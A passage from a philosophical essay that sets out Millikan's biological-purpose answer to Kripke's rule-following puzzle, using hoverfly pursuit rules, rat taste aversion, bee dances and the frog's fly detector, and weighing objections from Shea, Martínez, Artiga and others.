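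More recent work casts some doubt on the biology. In *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets*, Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues (2023) filmed males of one species chasing beads in an indoor arena one metre across. How fast a male turned at the start of a chase did not depend on the size or speed of the bead's image. They also point out that females usually fly much more slowly than 8 metres per second. In the arena, their median cruising speed was 0.35 metres per second, which is close to measurements in the field. Thyselius and colleagues caution that the males flew more slowly and started fewer chases indoors than outdoors, and that being indoors may have affected their territorial behaviour.

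If Collett and Land were wrong about the rule, Millikan could replace it with the correct one, because her argument requires only that conforming to some rule explains why the mechanism spread. On her view, which rule a fly has the purpose of conforming to depends on what happened to its ancestors, so biologists can be mistaken about the rule even after watching many flies.

### Velocities that no fly ever met

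Millikan now constructs a rival rule in the same way as Kripke constructed quus. Suppose that, by chance, no female in history ever approached a male in such a way that her image moved clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. The "quoverfly rule" treats this range as an exception:

- if the image is moving clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second, do nothing;
- otherwise, turn as the hoverfly rule requires.

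(The printed paper has "counterclockwise" in its statement of this rule, but the example needs "clockwise".)

Now suppose that a fly meets an image at 60° that is moving at 505° per second. The hoverfly rule gives

60° − 50.5° − 180° = −170.5°

and so requires a turn of 170.5° to the left. The quoverfly rule requires him to stay where he is. Yet the two rules agree about every chase that ever led to mating, just as plus and quus agree about every sum that Jones has done. If the fly's purpose were simply whatever fits the record of past successes, nothing would make it the hoverfly rule rather than the quoverfly rule.

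Millikan answers that a purpose depends on what *explains* those successes, so it is not enough for a rule to fit them. The males caught females because they turned through an angle that suited the position and speed of the image. It made no difference that the image was also moving at some speed outside the range from 500° to 510° per second.

She compares this to a red, fur-lined coat. It keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Nor does it keep her warm because it is fur-lined in the winter, even if she wears it only in winter. In general, if an explanation accounts for a result just as well without some complication, that complication does not help explain the result. Millikan does not defend a particular theory of explanation here, because she thinks this principle will hold on any reasonable theory.

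A variant of the example makes it easier to see that the extra clause contributes nothing. In *Naturalistic Reduction*, notes for a course on the philosophy of language, Yablo (2011) describes a rule on which the fly is supposed to destroy itself if it meets a velocity in the missing range. This rule fits the history of hoverflies as well as the other two do, because no fly ever had the chance to obey or disobey the clause. We could replace self-destruction with anything else and the rule would still fit, but no version of the clause helped any male find a mate.

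In this way, a finite history can set a standard for a case that has never come up. The history contains only particular turns, but the explanation of why they succeeded is a general relation between the angle of the turn and the position and velocity of the image, and it also covers an image moving at 505° per second. Yablo asks why exactly the quoverfly rule is not explanatory, and Millikan concedes that she is assuming an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like "grue".

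A dispositional theory would also pick out the hoverfly rule in this case. The males have never met an image moving at 505° per second, but they would turn if they did, because their mechanism has no gap at that speed. To show that purposes can do something that dispositions cannot, Millikan needs a case in which the flies' dispositions fit the wrong rule.

### A blind spot in every fly

Suppose instead that females do sometimes approach at these velocities, but males never respond because their mechanism unavoidably has a blind spot for clockwise velocities between 500° and 510° per second. All normal hoverflies have this blind spot, including those that mated. When the image moves at 505° per second, a healthy male stays where he is.

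The quoverfly rule now describes exactly what every normal hoverfly is disposed to do, and its extra clause captures a real difference in the flies' behaviour. Millikan rejects the rule because, on her view, a disposition corresponds to a purpose only if it helped to explain why the fly's ancestors reproduced, and staying still at 505° per second never helped a male to reproduce. The males that mated did so on occasions when they turned as the hoverfly rule requires. A male that stays still because of his blind spot is therefore failing to conform to the hoverfly rule, as any other member of his species would in his place, rather than displaying a competence at following the quoverfly rule.

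The table compares the two rules in the two situations.

| Situation and rule | Fits every chase that led to mating | Fits what normal flies are disposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Velocities never met: hoverfly rule | Yes | Yes |
| Velocities never met: quoverfly rule | Yes | No |
| Blind spot: hoverfly rule | Yes | No |
| Blind spot: quoverfly rule | Yes | Yes |

The record of past successes always fits both rules, and when there is a blind spot, the flies' dispositions fit the quoverfly rule. If Millikan is right, the explanation of those successes favours the hoverfly rule whether or not there is a blind spot.

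Millikan's reason for rejecting the quoverfly rule may seem too weak to settle the blind-spot case. It shows that staying still is not one of the fly's purposes, but not that turning 170.5° is. Every successful chase began with an image outside the blind spot, so perhaps the fly's purpose doesn't cover images inside it. In that case, nothing the fly does at 505° per second would be right or wrong.

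To rule this out, Millikan again needs the idle-clause argument from the coat case. The turns succeeded because of how the angle of the turn was related to the female's course, and that relation still holds between 500° and 510° per second. Adding that the males followed the rule *outside the blind spot* does not help explain why their turns led them to females, since the blind spot explains only why some males stayed put. If the idle-clause argument failed, Millikan could not use the blind-spot case to single out the hoverfly rule.

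### Regular mistakes and sums too long to do

If the argument works, it answers two of the problems Kripke raised for dispositional theories. One is the problem of error, since a simple dispositional theory would imply that hoverflies with the blind spot follow the quoverfly rule perfectly, just as it implies that Smith, who never carries, makes no mistake.

Warren's more careful theory has the same difficulty. The flies' failure to respond is general and stable, and it occurs when nothing is interfering with them, so it passes all his tests. Appealing to agreement within a community would not help either, because all the flies do the same thing.

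Millikan can say that every hoverfly makes a mistake every time it meets an image in this range. What the fly does depends on how its mechanism works now, but what it should do depends on what explains its ancestors' success, so it can be wrong however regularly it makes the same turn. Kripke asked for this distinction when he said that, whatever he is disposed to do, "there is a unique thing that I should do". At 505° per second, with the image at 60°, the hoverfly should turn 170.5° to the left.

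The other problem is that Jones's abilities are finite. The sceptic's redefined quus gives 5 only for sums too long for her to do, so it is built around those limits, just as the quoverfly rule is built around the flies' blind spot.

The same reply applies here, because a limit on what a mechanism can do becomes part of its purpose only if the limit helped to explain its success. Jones's inability to add extremely long numbers presumably did nothing to make her additions useful, so it gives us no reason to include an exception for long numbers in the rule she is trying to follow. She can have a purpose that covers infinitely many cases without having infinitely many dispositions. The hoverfly rule also covers infinitely many combinations of angle and velocity, though flies have met only finitely many.

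The blind spot differs from Jones's limits, however, in that flies respond to velocities on both sides of it, whereas the sums that are too long for Jones lie beyond all the sums she can do. On Millikan's account, a rule should extend as far as the explanation of past successes extends, and for the fly that explanation does not cover every velocity. A female flying at 8 metres per second and first seen at 0.7 metres cannot produce an image that moves at 2,000° per second, so nothing about the ancestors' success with females explains why a tenth of that velocity would be the right correction.

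Addition needs an explanation that is not limited in this way. A plausible one is that when we push two heaps of marbles together, the number in the combined heap is the sum of the numbers in the original two, whatever their size. If this is why giving the sums of small numbers was useful, it applies equally to large ones. But Jones learned to add. She did not inherit a mechanism that evolved for adding, as the fly inherited one for turning, so Millikan has to explain how learning can give someone a purpose that none of her ancestors had.

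## Learned rules and cases no ancestor ever met

A chick can follow its mother only after it has imprinted on her, which means learning to recognise her soon after hatching. Millikan uses this example to show that evolution can give an animal a purpose it cannot fulfil without learning something. She uses the same idea to explain how Jones can have the purpose of adding, although Jones was not born with it and her remote ancestors never had it.

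### The rat and the soap

If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it later refuses anything that tastes the same. Millikan takes this fact from the work of the psychologist John Garcia. The rat does not avoid food that merely looks like the suspect food or turns up in the same place. It also does not avoid new territory it explored or new nesting material it carried home just before it fell ill.

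Millikan infers that rats have an inborn, specialized mechanism. A proper function of this mechanism is to make the rat conform to a general rule: if you fall ill after eating something, never again eat anything with that taste. Following this proximal rule serves the distal rule of not eating poison.

Unlike a hoverfly, which can turn after a female without any lasting change in its body, a rat can conform to its rule only if its nervous system records the taste. Millikan does not think this difference affects the status of the rule. The mechanism helped ancestral rats when it made them conform to the rule, so conforming to it is one of the rat's purposes, just as turning correctly is one of the fly's.

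Now suppose that a rat eats soap and falls ill. It acquires a new purpose, which follows from the general rule together with the rat's own experience:

- General rule: if you fall ill after eating something, never again eat anything with that taste.
- Experience: this rat ate soap and then fell ill.
- Derived rule: do not eat what tastes like soap.

The rat cannot undo the meal or the illness, so it can conform to the general rule only by avoiding soap. This is true even if no other rat has ever fallen ill after eating soap. Similarly, a hoverfly can have the purpose of making a turn that no fly has ever had to make before.

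According to Millikan, a rat that falls ill after eating soap immediately acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever avoided it before. The purpose therefore can't be a record of what rats have done. It can't be a disposition either, because a rat that can't remember the taste due to brain damage will go on eating soap and so fail to do what it is supposed to do.

Some critics think Millikan's theory cannot give a function to anything that first appears during one animal's lifetime, because nothing selected it. Roloff replies that they have misunderstood derived functions, and that every theory that bases functions on selection needs derived functions. Kingsbury (2006), in *A proper understanding of Millikan*, also argues that the details of the theory answer the objection about new mental states.

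### Purposes that do the animal no good

Millikan suspects that soap does not make rats ill. Perhaps the rat in the example caught an infection soon after its meal. In that case, avoiding soap will not protect it from poison, but the rat is still supposed to avoid soap, because the general rule is to avoid a food if illness followed eating it, whatever caused the illness.

Following a derived rule can even kill the animal. A rat that falls ill after eating corn acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like corn, even if it will starve without corn. Similarly, a hoverfly that follows its inborn rule perfectly may dart after a bird that had not noticed it, and the bird may eat it.

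In these examples, what a creature is supposed to do differs from what is good for it. A theory of meaning must distinguish the two, because the correctness of an answer should not depend on its consequences. If somebody offered Jones a prize for saying that 68 + 57 is 5, the answer would still be wrong.

They also show how much a learned standard depends on the experience behind it. Smith, who never carries, may have had ordinary lessons but failed to learn properly from them. In that case Smith is like the rat that fails to remember the taste, and has the purpose of adding but does not fulfil it. Alternatively, a teacher may have trained Smith not to carry, and praised the answer 28 for 19 + 19. Smith is then like the rat with the infection, whose learning mechanism worked normally on misleading experience, and the rule Smith acquired is probably addition without carrying. Two people with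 the same dispositions can therefore be following different rules.

A learned purpose need not be natural in the everyday sense. Millikan's example is a circus poodle that rides a bicycle. The dog has inborn mechanisms for developing skills and combining them in ways that get it dinner wherever it lives. In a circus, riding a bicycle gets it dinner, so balancing on the bicycle is one of its purposes, although no wild ancestor did it. Making the audience laugh is an accidental effect and not one of the dog's purposes.

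Millikan can state the rat's general rule, so anyone can check what follows from it. She cannot state one for the poodle, and says only that the principles behind its learning are largely unknown but "surely quite definite and detailed". We can still tell that balancing is a purpose and amusing the audience is not, provided we know that the poodle learned to balance because balancing brought it food.

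Millikan expects the same to hold for more general kinds of learning. Many psychologists once believed that all animals learn by the same principles, such as those of operant conditioning, in which a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did just before. If they were right, she argues, there would have to be a very general explanation of why these principles helped animals survive. It would have to cover how animals group situations and actions as "the same" again, how this led them often enough to the real causes of their rewards, and how the rewards were connected with their well-being. This explanation, applied to one animal's experience, would settle what that animal was trying to learn.

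### From lessons in arithmetic to "plus"

People also learn to follow rules they have never put into words. Fowke (2009), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought*, gives the example of swimmers, who stay afloat partly by keeping more air than usual in their lungs when they breathe out. A swimmer may never have thought of the rule "do not fully exhale", but following it helps explain how she succeeds in what she is consciously trying to do.

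Arithmetic is more complicated, because people reason, form new concepts and even learn new ways of learning. Millikan argues that they must still do this using a finite number of inborn mechanisms, each with its own functions. She calls the rules that people have as biological purposes "*Homo sapiens* rules". When these mechanisms work properly, the resulting behaviour has a description that captures its purpose and many other accurate descriptions that do not. Blinking, for example, points the eyelashes towards the navel, but that is not its purpose. Similarly, "computing quus" may accurately describe Jones's past sums without capturing their purpose.

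Millikan cautiously concludes that whatever we mean by "plus" comes from our experience together with evolutionary design, unless we do arithmetic only because our cognitive systems have broken down completely. People with similar minds and similar training presumably mean the same thing by it. The rules involved are probably very abstract rules for forming concepts, and she expects the explanation of why they work to involve "very deep and general principles of ontology", meaning principles about what kinds of things exist. She leaves it to psychologists to find out what the rules are and how ordinary arithmetic lessons give people the capacity to mean plus.

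Millikan showed much more for the rat, where a stated rule and a stated experience entailed a particular new rule. For arithmetic, she argues that some inborn rules, applied to a person's training, yield some purpose, but she does not state the rules or derive the purpose. At most, her argument shows that *some* fact settles what Jones means by "plus", not that Jones means addition. The point about similar minds does not help, because people with similar minds and lessons could all have the purpose of computing quus. To those who ask how we know that we don't have that purpose, she replies that if we did, "plus" would mean quus in our own reports too. This reply does not show that Jones means addition either.

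A proof that some fact settles the matter would still seriously weaken the case of Kripke's sceptic. We can know that molecules settle whether a kettle is boiling without knowing what the molecules are doing. But Millikan has not proved this about human meaning without a further assumption. Fowke describes Millikan's solution as an inference to the best explanation, given the assumption that there are facts about what we intend, and remarks that it can seem simply to beg the question. The remark is fair for human intentions but less fair for the hoverfly argument, which starts from natural selection. Someone who doubts that words have meanings has no special reason to doubt natural selection.

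The psychology also matters more than Millikan's division of labour suggests. Suppose children have an inborn mechanism whose function is to pick up procedures that have proved useful to other people. Jones's teacher shows her how to add, which is useful because it gives the sum, so Jones acquires the purpose of giving the sum. If the mechanism's function is instead to win the approval of adults, her purpose may be to give whatever answer the teacher would approve, in which case she is supposed to give the wrong number if the teacher miscounts. Both hypotheses fit a child who has had a careful teacher, but only the first makes addition the standard for her answers. Millikan's account therefore gives the right result for "plus" only if human learning works in something like the first way.

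### Could the inborn rule have an exception?

The sceptic can also question the inborn rules themselves. The rat's general rule has a finite history, so it has rivals just as addition does. Imagine that no rat before this one ever fell ill after eating soap, and consider this rule:

- if you fall ill after eating something that does not taste of soap, never again eat anything with that taste;
- if you fall ill after eating something that tastes of soap, go on eating it.

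This rule agrees with the original one in every case where the mechanism helped a rat survive. If it is the rat's real inborn rule, the rat that fell ill after eating soap is supposed to eat more soap. Any uncertainty about the inborn rule carries over to all the rules derived from it, so an appeal to learning seems to have moved Kripke's problem from the learned rules to the inborn one without solving it.

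The charge is more pressing for humans. Schools and written sums are too recent to have shaped the mechanisms people learn with. The sceptic can therefore propose that humans have the purpose of generalising from their teachers' examples in the ordinary way, except when the examples are sums, and that they should then answer 5 whenever a sum includes a number beyond those in the examples. Nothing that happened while those mechanisms evolved conflicts with this proposal.

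Millikan's best reply is to use the idle-clause argument again. Avoiding a taste protected ancestral rats because food with that taste had often made them ill. The fact that the taste was not that of soap made no difference to their survival, so an exception for soap has no place in the explanation of why the mechanism spread. Similarly, the fact that our ancestors' examples were not sums does not explain why generalising from them was useful. If the argument rules out the quoverfly rule, it also rules out these exceptions.

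The reply also prevents a regress. Unlike Jones, who had to interpret her instruction to "count", the rat does not interpret its inborn rule. The rule is the rat's because of why the mechanism spread, and this explanation is not a further rule that the rat has to follow. The sceptic can ask Millikan's question again about inborn rules, but the answer does not depend on a higher level of learning.

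This defence has a weak point, however. The idle-clause argument removes an exception from a rule we already have. We know the rat's general rule, so we can see that the clause about soap is an addition to it. But nobody has stated the human rules, and a general principle of learning must include some way of treating new cases as the same as old ones. A sceptic need not add an exception about sums if the principle itself groups new cases strangely, so that for a human learner "doing the same again" with larger numbers means answering 5. To exclude this, Millikan has to say that such a grouping is objectively more complicated than the ordinary one. She assumed this about the hoverfly and quoverfly rules, but here she has to apply the assumption to principles she cannot describe.

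### Dances that no bee ever danced

Philosophers of language face a similar problem in explaining productivity, our ability to have and express indefinitely many thoughts. If meaning depends on history, it is hard to see how a sentence nobody has used before can mean anything. In *Teleosemantics* (2014), Leahy explains how Millikan draws an answer from her account of what makes something a representation.

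Her favourite example is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance from the vertical matches the angle between the directions of the nectar and the sun. If a bee dances at 10° to the vertical, the nectar should be 10° off the line from the hive to the sun. Millikan calls this kind of correspondence a mapping rule. The rule also explains why the dance is about nectar rather than oxygen, though the watching bees need both to succeed. The dance varies with the location of the nectar and not with anything to do with oxygen, as Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) point out in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Millikan.

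Suppose that, by chance, no bee has ever danced at 84°. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains how such a dance can still have a definite content. The mechanism that produces dances has the function of making other bees fly in a direction that corresponds to the angle of the dance. This relation gives a dance at 84° the derived function of sending them 84° from the direction of the sun. The dance also indicates distance, so new combinations are possible. For example, bees may have danced at 84° and danced for nectar 300 metres away, but never done both in one dance.

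Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, accepts that new signals and mental states have content because selected mechanisms produce them, but doubts that they have functions of their own. If a dance sends bees to a place without nectar, we can say that the mechanism should have produced a different dance, but it sounds odd to say that the dance itself should have done something else. The rat with brain damage supports Martínez. It is supposed to avoid soap, but it has formed no memory of the taste that could have a derived function, so the purpose of avoiding soap must belong to the rat or to its learning mechanism. Millikan's answer to Kripke can survive this correction, since the sceptic asks about Jones's purpose, not the purpose of each of her answers.

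Mapping rules are more controversial. The existence of a mapping from angles to directions cannot fix the new dance's content, that is, which way the watching bees should fly. A one-to-one mapping, or isomorphism, is only a way of pairing the members of two sets, and Shea emphasises that wherever there is one such mapping there are many. For example, we could pair a dance at 84° with the opposite direction, 264°, and a dance at 264° with the direction 84°, and keep every other pairing the same. If no bee ever danced at either angle, this mapping fits the history of bees just as well as the ordinary one.

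Martínez (2011), in *Teleosemantics and Productivity*, objects to mapping rules on related grounds, arguing that a theory that tries to explain content in purely natural terms is not entitled to use them. The 2010 work calls them a "covert intentional element". One of its examples is a mechanism that switches on when something round and orange is nearby, which is usually a peach. The mapping pairs each occasion when the mechanism switches on with food at that place shortly before. It even covers an occasion on Mars, where the causes that link round orange things with food are absent. The mapping thus extends further than the causal facts that were supposed to justify it.

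Leahy (2016), in *Simplicity and elegance in Millikan’s account of productivity*, recognises this criticism as a version of Kripke's argument that is logically weaker than the original and so harder to refute. Leahy answers that mapping functions only describe the features that determine what a signal means. Shea similarly concludes that a natural relation between bees' dances and the location of nectar explains the bees' past success, and that the mapping only describes this relation. According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan largely accepts Shea's point and says that she had natural relations in mind all along. Leahy, however, finds that this view of mapping functions does not fit perfectly with Millikan's 1990 reply to Kripke. Leahy therefore modifies the reply, but thinks the change does not undermine Millikan's view.

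The same clarification applies to the hoverfly and quoverfly rules, which map images to turns. Neither formula has any authority over the fly. If Millikan is right, the hoverfly formula merely describes the relation that explains why earlier males succeeded.

### Lists and procedures

Not every history of use extends to new cases in this way. Shea illustrates this with two imaginary codes in which bees indicate distance by the number of waggles. In the first, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The second assigns the same distances to the numbers of waggles in an arbitrary order. The last row of the table adds a signal that no bee has used.

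| Waggles | Systematic code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |
| 6 (never used) | 50 m | no answer |

Either code could help bees find nectar, and natural selection could preserve either. But if the bees respond to the first code through a single systematic mechanism, then six waggles should send them 50 metres. The second code is only a list of separate responses, and Shea concludes that it gives no content to a signal not on the list.

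Millikan disagrees with part of this. As Ryder and colleagues report, she holds that arbitrary codes are productive too, because they display a more limited natural correspondence that she calls "substitutional". Even a simple signal can concern something new. When a beaver slaps its tail to warn of danger, each slap concerns danger at a new time and often in a new place. But this kind of novelty would not determine what a bee should do about six waggles or what Jones should answer to 68 + 57.

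Shea's distinction is therefore more useful for arithmetic. A child might memorise all the sums of numbers up to ten and learn nothing else about adding. She answers from a list, so on Shea's view her mechanism does not determine what she should say about 68 + 57. Millikan's test gives a less clear result. The answers on the list were useful because they were all sums, which suggests a general purpose, but the child recalled each one separately, and nothing in how she did so could lead her to an answer for 68 + 57.

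Jones adds 68 and 57 in columns instead of working from a list of that kind. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Then she adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, which makes 125. She has done each of these steps many times, and only the combination is new, as in a dance that combines a familiar angle with a familiar distance. Warren treated such steps as dispositions and so had to find a way to exclude the faulty ones. If the steps have purposes, Jones is still supposed to carry even if she forgets to whenever she is tired.

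## Which effect was selected: the image on the eye, the female or something else

Jones carries the 1 to get the sum. Similarly, a male hoverfly turns according to the image on his eye to catch females. Turning this way and catching females both helped his ancestors reproduce, so his history seems to give him more than one purpose. This raises the problem of functional indeterminacy: if several ordinary descriptions of what his ancestors did all help explain their success, which one describes what he is supposed to do?

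### Turning, catching and chasing everything

Millikan considers three rules that might describe the male's purposes:

- **Proximal rule:** turn through the angle that the position and speed of the image require.
- **Distal rule:** if you see a female, catch her.
- **Overkill rule:** dart after everything that flies past and looks about half a degree wide, whether it is a female, a male, a bird or a plane.

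Millikan accepts both the proximal and the distal rule as purposes of the fly. The proximal rule is the means to the distal one, because any normal explanation of how males caught females has to include the fact that the males first turned in the right way.

The male is much better at following the proximal rule than the distal one. To turn correctly, he needs little more than a healthy body. To catch a female, he also needs light enough wind and a female of normal size, flying at normal speed and perhaps willing to mate. But he can have a purpose that he seldom achieves, as a sperm does.

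The overkill rule describes the male's behaviour more accurately than the distal rule does, since he chases almost anything of the right apparent size. But Millikan rejects it because males reproduced only when they caught a female. Chasing birds is a side effect of following the proximal rule where there are birds. A male that darts after a distant bird shows competence only at the proximal rule.

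The same flight can therefore be correct by the proximal rule but a failure by the distal rule, just as a cook can follow a recipe perfectly and still produce a bad cake because the oven is faulty.

### Sentences that are true without evidence

Millikan uses distal rules to intervene in a dispute about truth. On a realist view, "It is snowing in Atlanta" is true if and only if it is snowing in Atlanta, whether or not anyone can tell. Millikan calls rules of this kind correspondence truth rules. On a verificationist view, the rules that give sentences their meaning concern evidence, and specify when a speaker would be justified in asserting them. Michael Dummett argued that speakers could only ever grasp rules about evidence, and Hilary Putnam came to agree. In outline, the argument is:

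1. The rules for a sentence must show up in what speakers are able to do with it.
2. What speakers learn to do is respond with sentences to their experiences and to other sentences.
3. Nobody can respond in this way to snow of which there is no evidence.
4. So the rules that speakers grasp are about evidence, not about snow.

Millikan agrees that the rules must show up in speakers' abilities. But she thinks the argument treats an ability as a set of dispositions, which would rule out distal rules from the start. How anyone interacts with a distant thing depends on what lies in between, so a simple disposition can only be to respond to what reaches the body. The male hoverfly is at best disposed to follow the proximal rule, and Millikan asks whether that means he lacks the ability to catch females.

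On Millikan's account, a sincere speaker has the purpose of saying what is true. The speaker follows rules about evidence as a means to this, just as the fly follows the proximal rule as a means to catching females. She can therefore have excellent evidence for a false sentence, and there can be truths for which she has no evidence.

This account also explains how people who rely on different evidence can speak the same language. A male housefly follows the same distal rule as the hoverfly, but he catches females by tracking them instead of intercepting them. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, spoke English even though she relied on very different evidence from most people. Strictly speaking, no two people share their rules about evidence, because each person's rules concern what happens at that person's own nerve endings. If Smith could learn only about Jones's nerve endings from Jones's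 sentences, Smith would have little reason to listen.

Millikan also doesn't think that speaking falsely means failing to conform to other speakers. She compares it to failing at jackstraws, a game in which players try to pick up one straw without moving the others. Whether a player has moved another straw doesn't depend on what the community agrees, and learning the rules better won't make a clumsy player less clumsy.

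Millikan concludes only that truth rules *may* be distal, and her 1990 paper does not explain how people learn them. If purposes can be distal, her conclusion is enough to answer an argument that nobody could grasp such rules. But if there is no fact about whether the hoverfly's purpose concerns females or merely things that look like females, there may also be no fact about whether a speaker's purpose concerns snow or merely evidence of snow.

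### The frog that snaps at specks

The overkill rule is easy to reject because its list of birds and planes does nothing to explain how males caught females. Without the list, the rule becomes "chase things that look about half a degree wide", and males did catch females by doing that. It is harder to say why this shorter rule is not one of the fly's purposes.

Philosophers usually discuss this difficulty using the leopard frog. When a small, dark object moves across a frog's field of view, the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows whatever it catches. It can't tell a fly from a pellet, but in the places where frogs evolved, enough of these objects were flies. (Frogs eat other things too, but most of the literature ignores this.) Some state of the frog's brain connects seeing the object with snapping at it. There are at least three plausible accounts of what this signal means:

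- there is a fly;
- there is frog food;
- there is something small, dark and moving.

These accounts disagree about when the frog is making a mistake. If it snaps at a pellet, its signal is false on the first two accounts but true on the third.

In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that appealing to natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's detector is for flies or for small, dark, moving things. He assumed for simplicity that all the small, dark, moving things around frogs were flies, and vice versa. In that case, every useful snap at a fly was also a useful snap at a small, dark, moving thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fodor concluded that we can describe the detector's function in either way. But if the meaning of the signal depends on how we choose to describe it, we have not explained meaning in natural terms.

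The problem arises even without Fodor's assumption that the two always occur together. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez proves a similar result for the mechanism that responds to round, orange things, which are usually peaches. We can apply the same reasoning to the frog, using invented figures. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times and catches 80 flies and 20 bits of debris, and that each fly brings 10 units of benefit and each bit of debris does 1 unit of harm.

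- If the detector is for flies, it was right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and the total benefit is (80 × 10) − (20 × 1) = 780.
- If it is for small, dark, moving things, it was right 100 times with an average benefit of 7.8, and the total is 100 × 7.8 = 780.

Changing the description reclassifies some errors as successes, but it doesn't change what the frog ate. The total benefit is the same, so we can't determine which description is correct from the detector's benefit.

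### Selection of and selection for

The usual first reply to Fodor relies on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the toy Sober used to illustrate it. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes, which are larger in the upper layer than in the lower. A child puts in small red balls, medium-sized blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy. The red balls end up at the bottom, the blue ones in the middle and the yellow ones at the top.

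There was selection *of* red balls, since all the balls at the bottom are red, but selection *for* smallness only, since their size is what let them fall through the holes. A small green ball would have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not. Similarly, hearts were selected for pumping, not for thumping. So Fodor is wrong if he means that selection can never distinguish two properties that always occur together.

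Defenders of teleosemantics have applied the same test to the frog. If small, dark, moving things had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved a detector for them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. This suggests that the detector was selected for detecting flies.

By the same test, however, the signal may mean "food", because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect some other food. Artiga reports that Kim Sterelny used this kind of argument to conclude that the signal means "fly", whereas Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro used it to conclude that it means "food". In 1995 Goode and Griffiths extended the argument. If food had not increased frogs' fitness, there would have been no selection for catching it. By this reasoning, the signal means "something that increases fitness", and so does every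 other evolved signal. They considered this result absurd.

Goode and Griffiths thought that the mistake was to compare properties at different levels of explanation. It makes sense to ask whether a toy sorts balls by colour or by size, but not whether it sorts them by redness or by colour, because sorting by redness is a way of sorting by colour. On their view, several descriptions of the frog are correct, and each is useful to a different science. A neuroanatomist, for example, can say that the frog detects dark specks, and an ecologist that it detects flies.

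Artiga objects that the frog's signal would then mean different things depending on what the observer wanted to explain, so its meaning would no longer be explained in natural terms. Artiga also denies that "fly" is related to "food" as "red" is to "coloured", because there could be a fly that wasn't food, but nothing can be red without being coloured. Even so, Artiga agrees with Goode and Griffiths that Sober's distinction doesn't solve the problem.

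In the toy, only size affects the outcome, not colour, whereas in the frog more than one property mattered. Frogs got fed by responding to small, dark, moving things, and this helped them survive because those things were food. If the things had not been small, dark and moving, or had not been food, the detector would not have spread.

The same is true of other traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground. There they found richer pasture, so they were healthier and had more offspring. The haemoglobin was selected for each of these effects.

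### How the frog differs from quus

The frog's problem looks like Kripke's, because in both cases several rules fit the same history. But Millikan can reject quus because its extra clause plays no part in explaining that history. She can't use this argument against "small, dark, moving thing" or "food", because neither description contains such a clause.

Quus and grue seem to be stitched together from unrelated parts, but flies, food and dark specks are ordinary, so we also can't settle the frog's case by dismissing one of the rivals as artificial. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga sets aside rivals such as "mosquito or flying pig" as artificial. Following Sterelny, Artiga holds that everyone has to explain why such properties are different, so it is unfair to demand an explanation from theories of meaning in particular.

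The two problems therefore need separate solutions. Someone could show that quus is objectively artificial and still not know what the frog's signal means. A convincing argument that the signal means "food" would still not rule out "food until next Tuesday, and pebbles after that".

### What the user of the signal needs

Millikan's own solution is to look at the systems that use the signal. The signal helps the frog's tongue and stomach perform their own functions. When they succeeded in feeding the frog, they did so because there was food where the tongue landed, and it made no difference whether the food was dark. Millikan therefore holds that the signal means that there is frog food.

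This account successfully excludes events too early in the causal chain. A pattern of light on the retina can't feed the frog, so the signal doesn't mean that there is such a pattern. The account also gives the intuitive result that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

But food helped a frog only if it was free of poison and infection and no crow was waiting beside it. If the signal means whatever was needed for success, it seems to mean something like "uninfected, unpoisoned food with no crow nearby". Neander raised the same objection about the hoverfly. The females that helped males to become ancestors were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, which seems to imply that a male makes a mistake if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat.

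Millikan answered that the system that *produces* the signal must also have some way of responding to what the signal means. A male hoverfly's eyes pick up no signs of fertility, so on her view his signal can't mean "fertile female". Martínez replies that a signal can carry information about fertility without any special sign of it. Suppose that 1,000 objects fly past a male, that 100 of them are females, and that 90 of the females are fertile. If his detector fires at 200 objects, including all the females, the chance that an object is a fertile female rises from 9% to 45% when the detector fires.

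| Group of objects | Number | Fertile females | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that flies past | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Everything that sets off the detector | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All females | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Females that set off the detector | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Millikan compares the last two rows. Once we know that the object is a female, the signal does not make her more likely to be fertile. Martínez compares the first two rows, where the signal makes a fertile female five times as likely. He argues that Millikan gives no good reason to prefer her comparison, especially since she uses a comparison like his to show that the signal carries information about hoverflies.

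According to Martínez, Millikan told him in reply that she might have to accept that the signal means "fertile female", but that its meaning could go no further, because the signal carries no information about whether the female will later be eaten. On this view, the indeterminacy is limited to neighbouring descriptions and does not extend to every condition that contributed to success. Martínez doubts that it is so limited, because if most fertile females survive to lay eggs, and there are stable reasons why they do, then the signal also makes it more likely that there is a female who will survive.

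Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's answer look stranger. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation makes some of them see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, their new brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. We would like to say instead that the kimu see red, and they would run towards a red flag even if somebody had planted it among a crowd of snorf.

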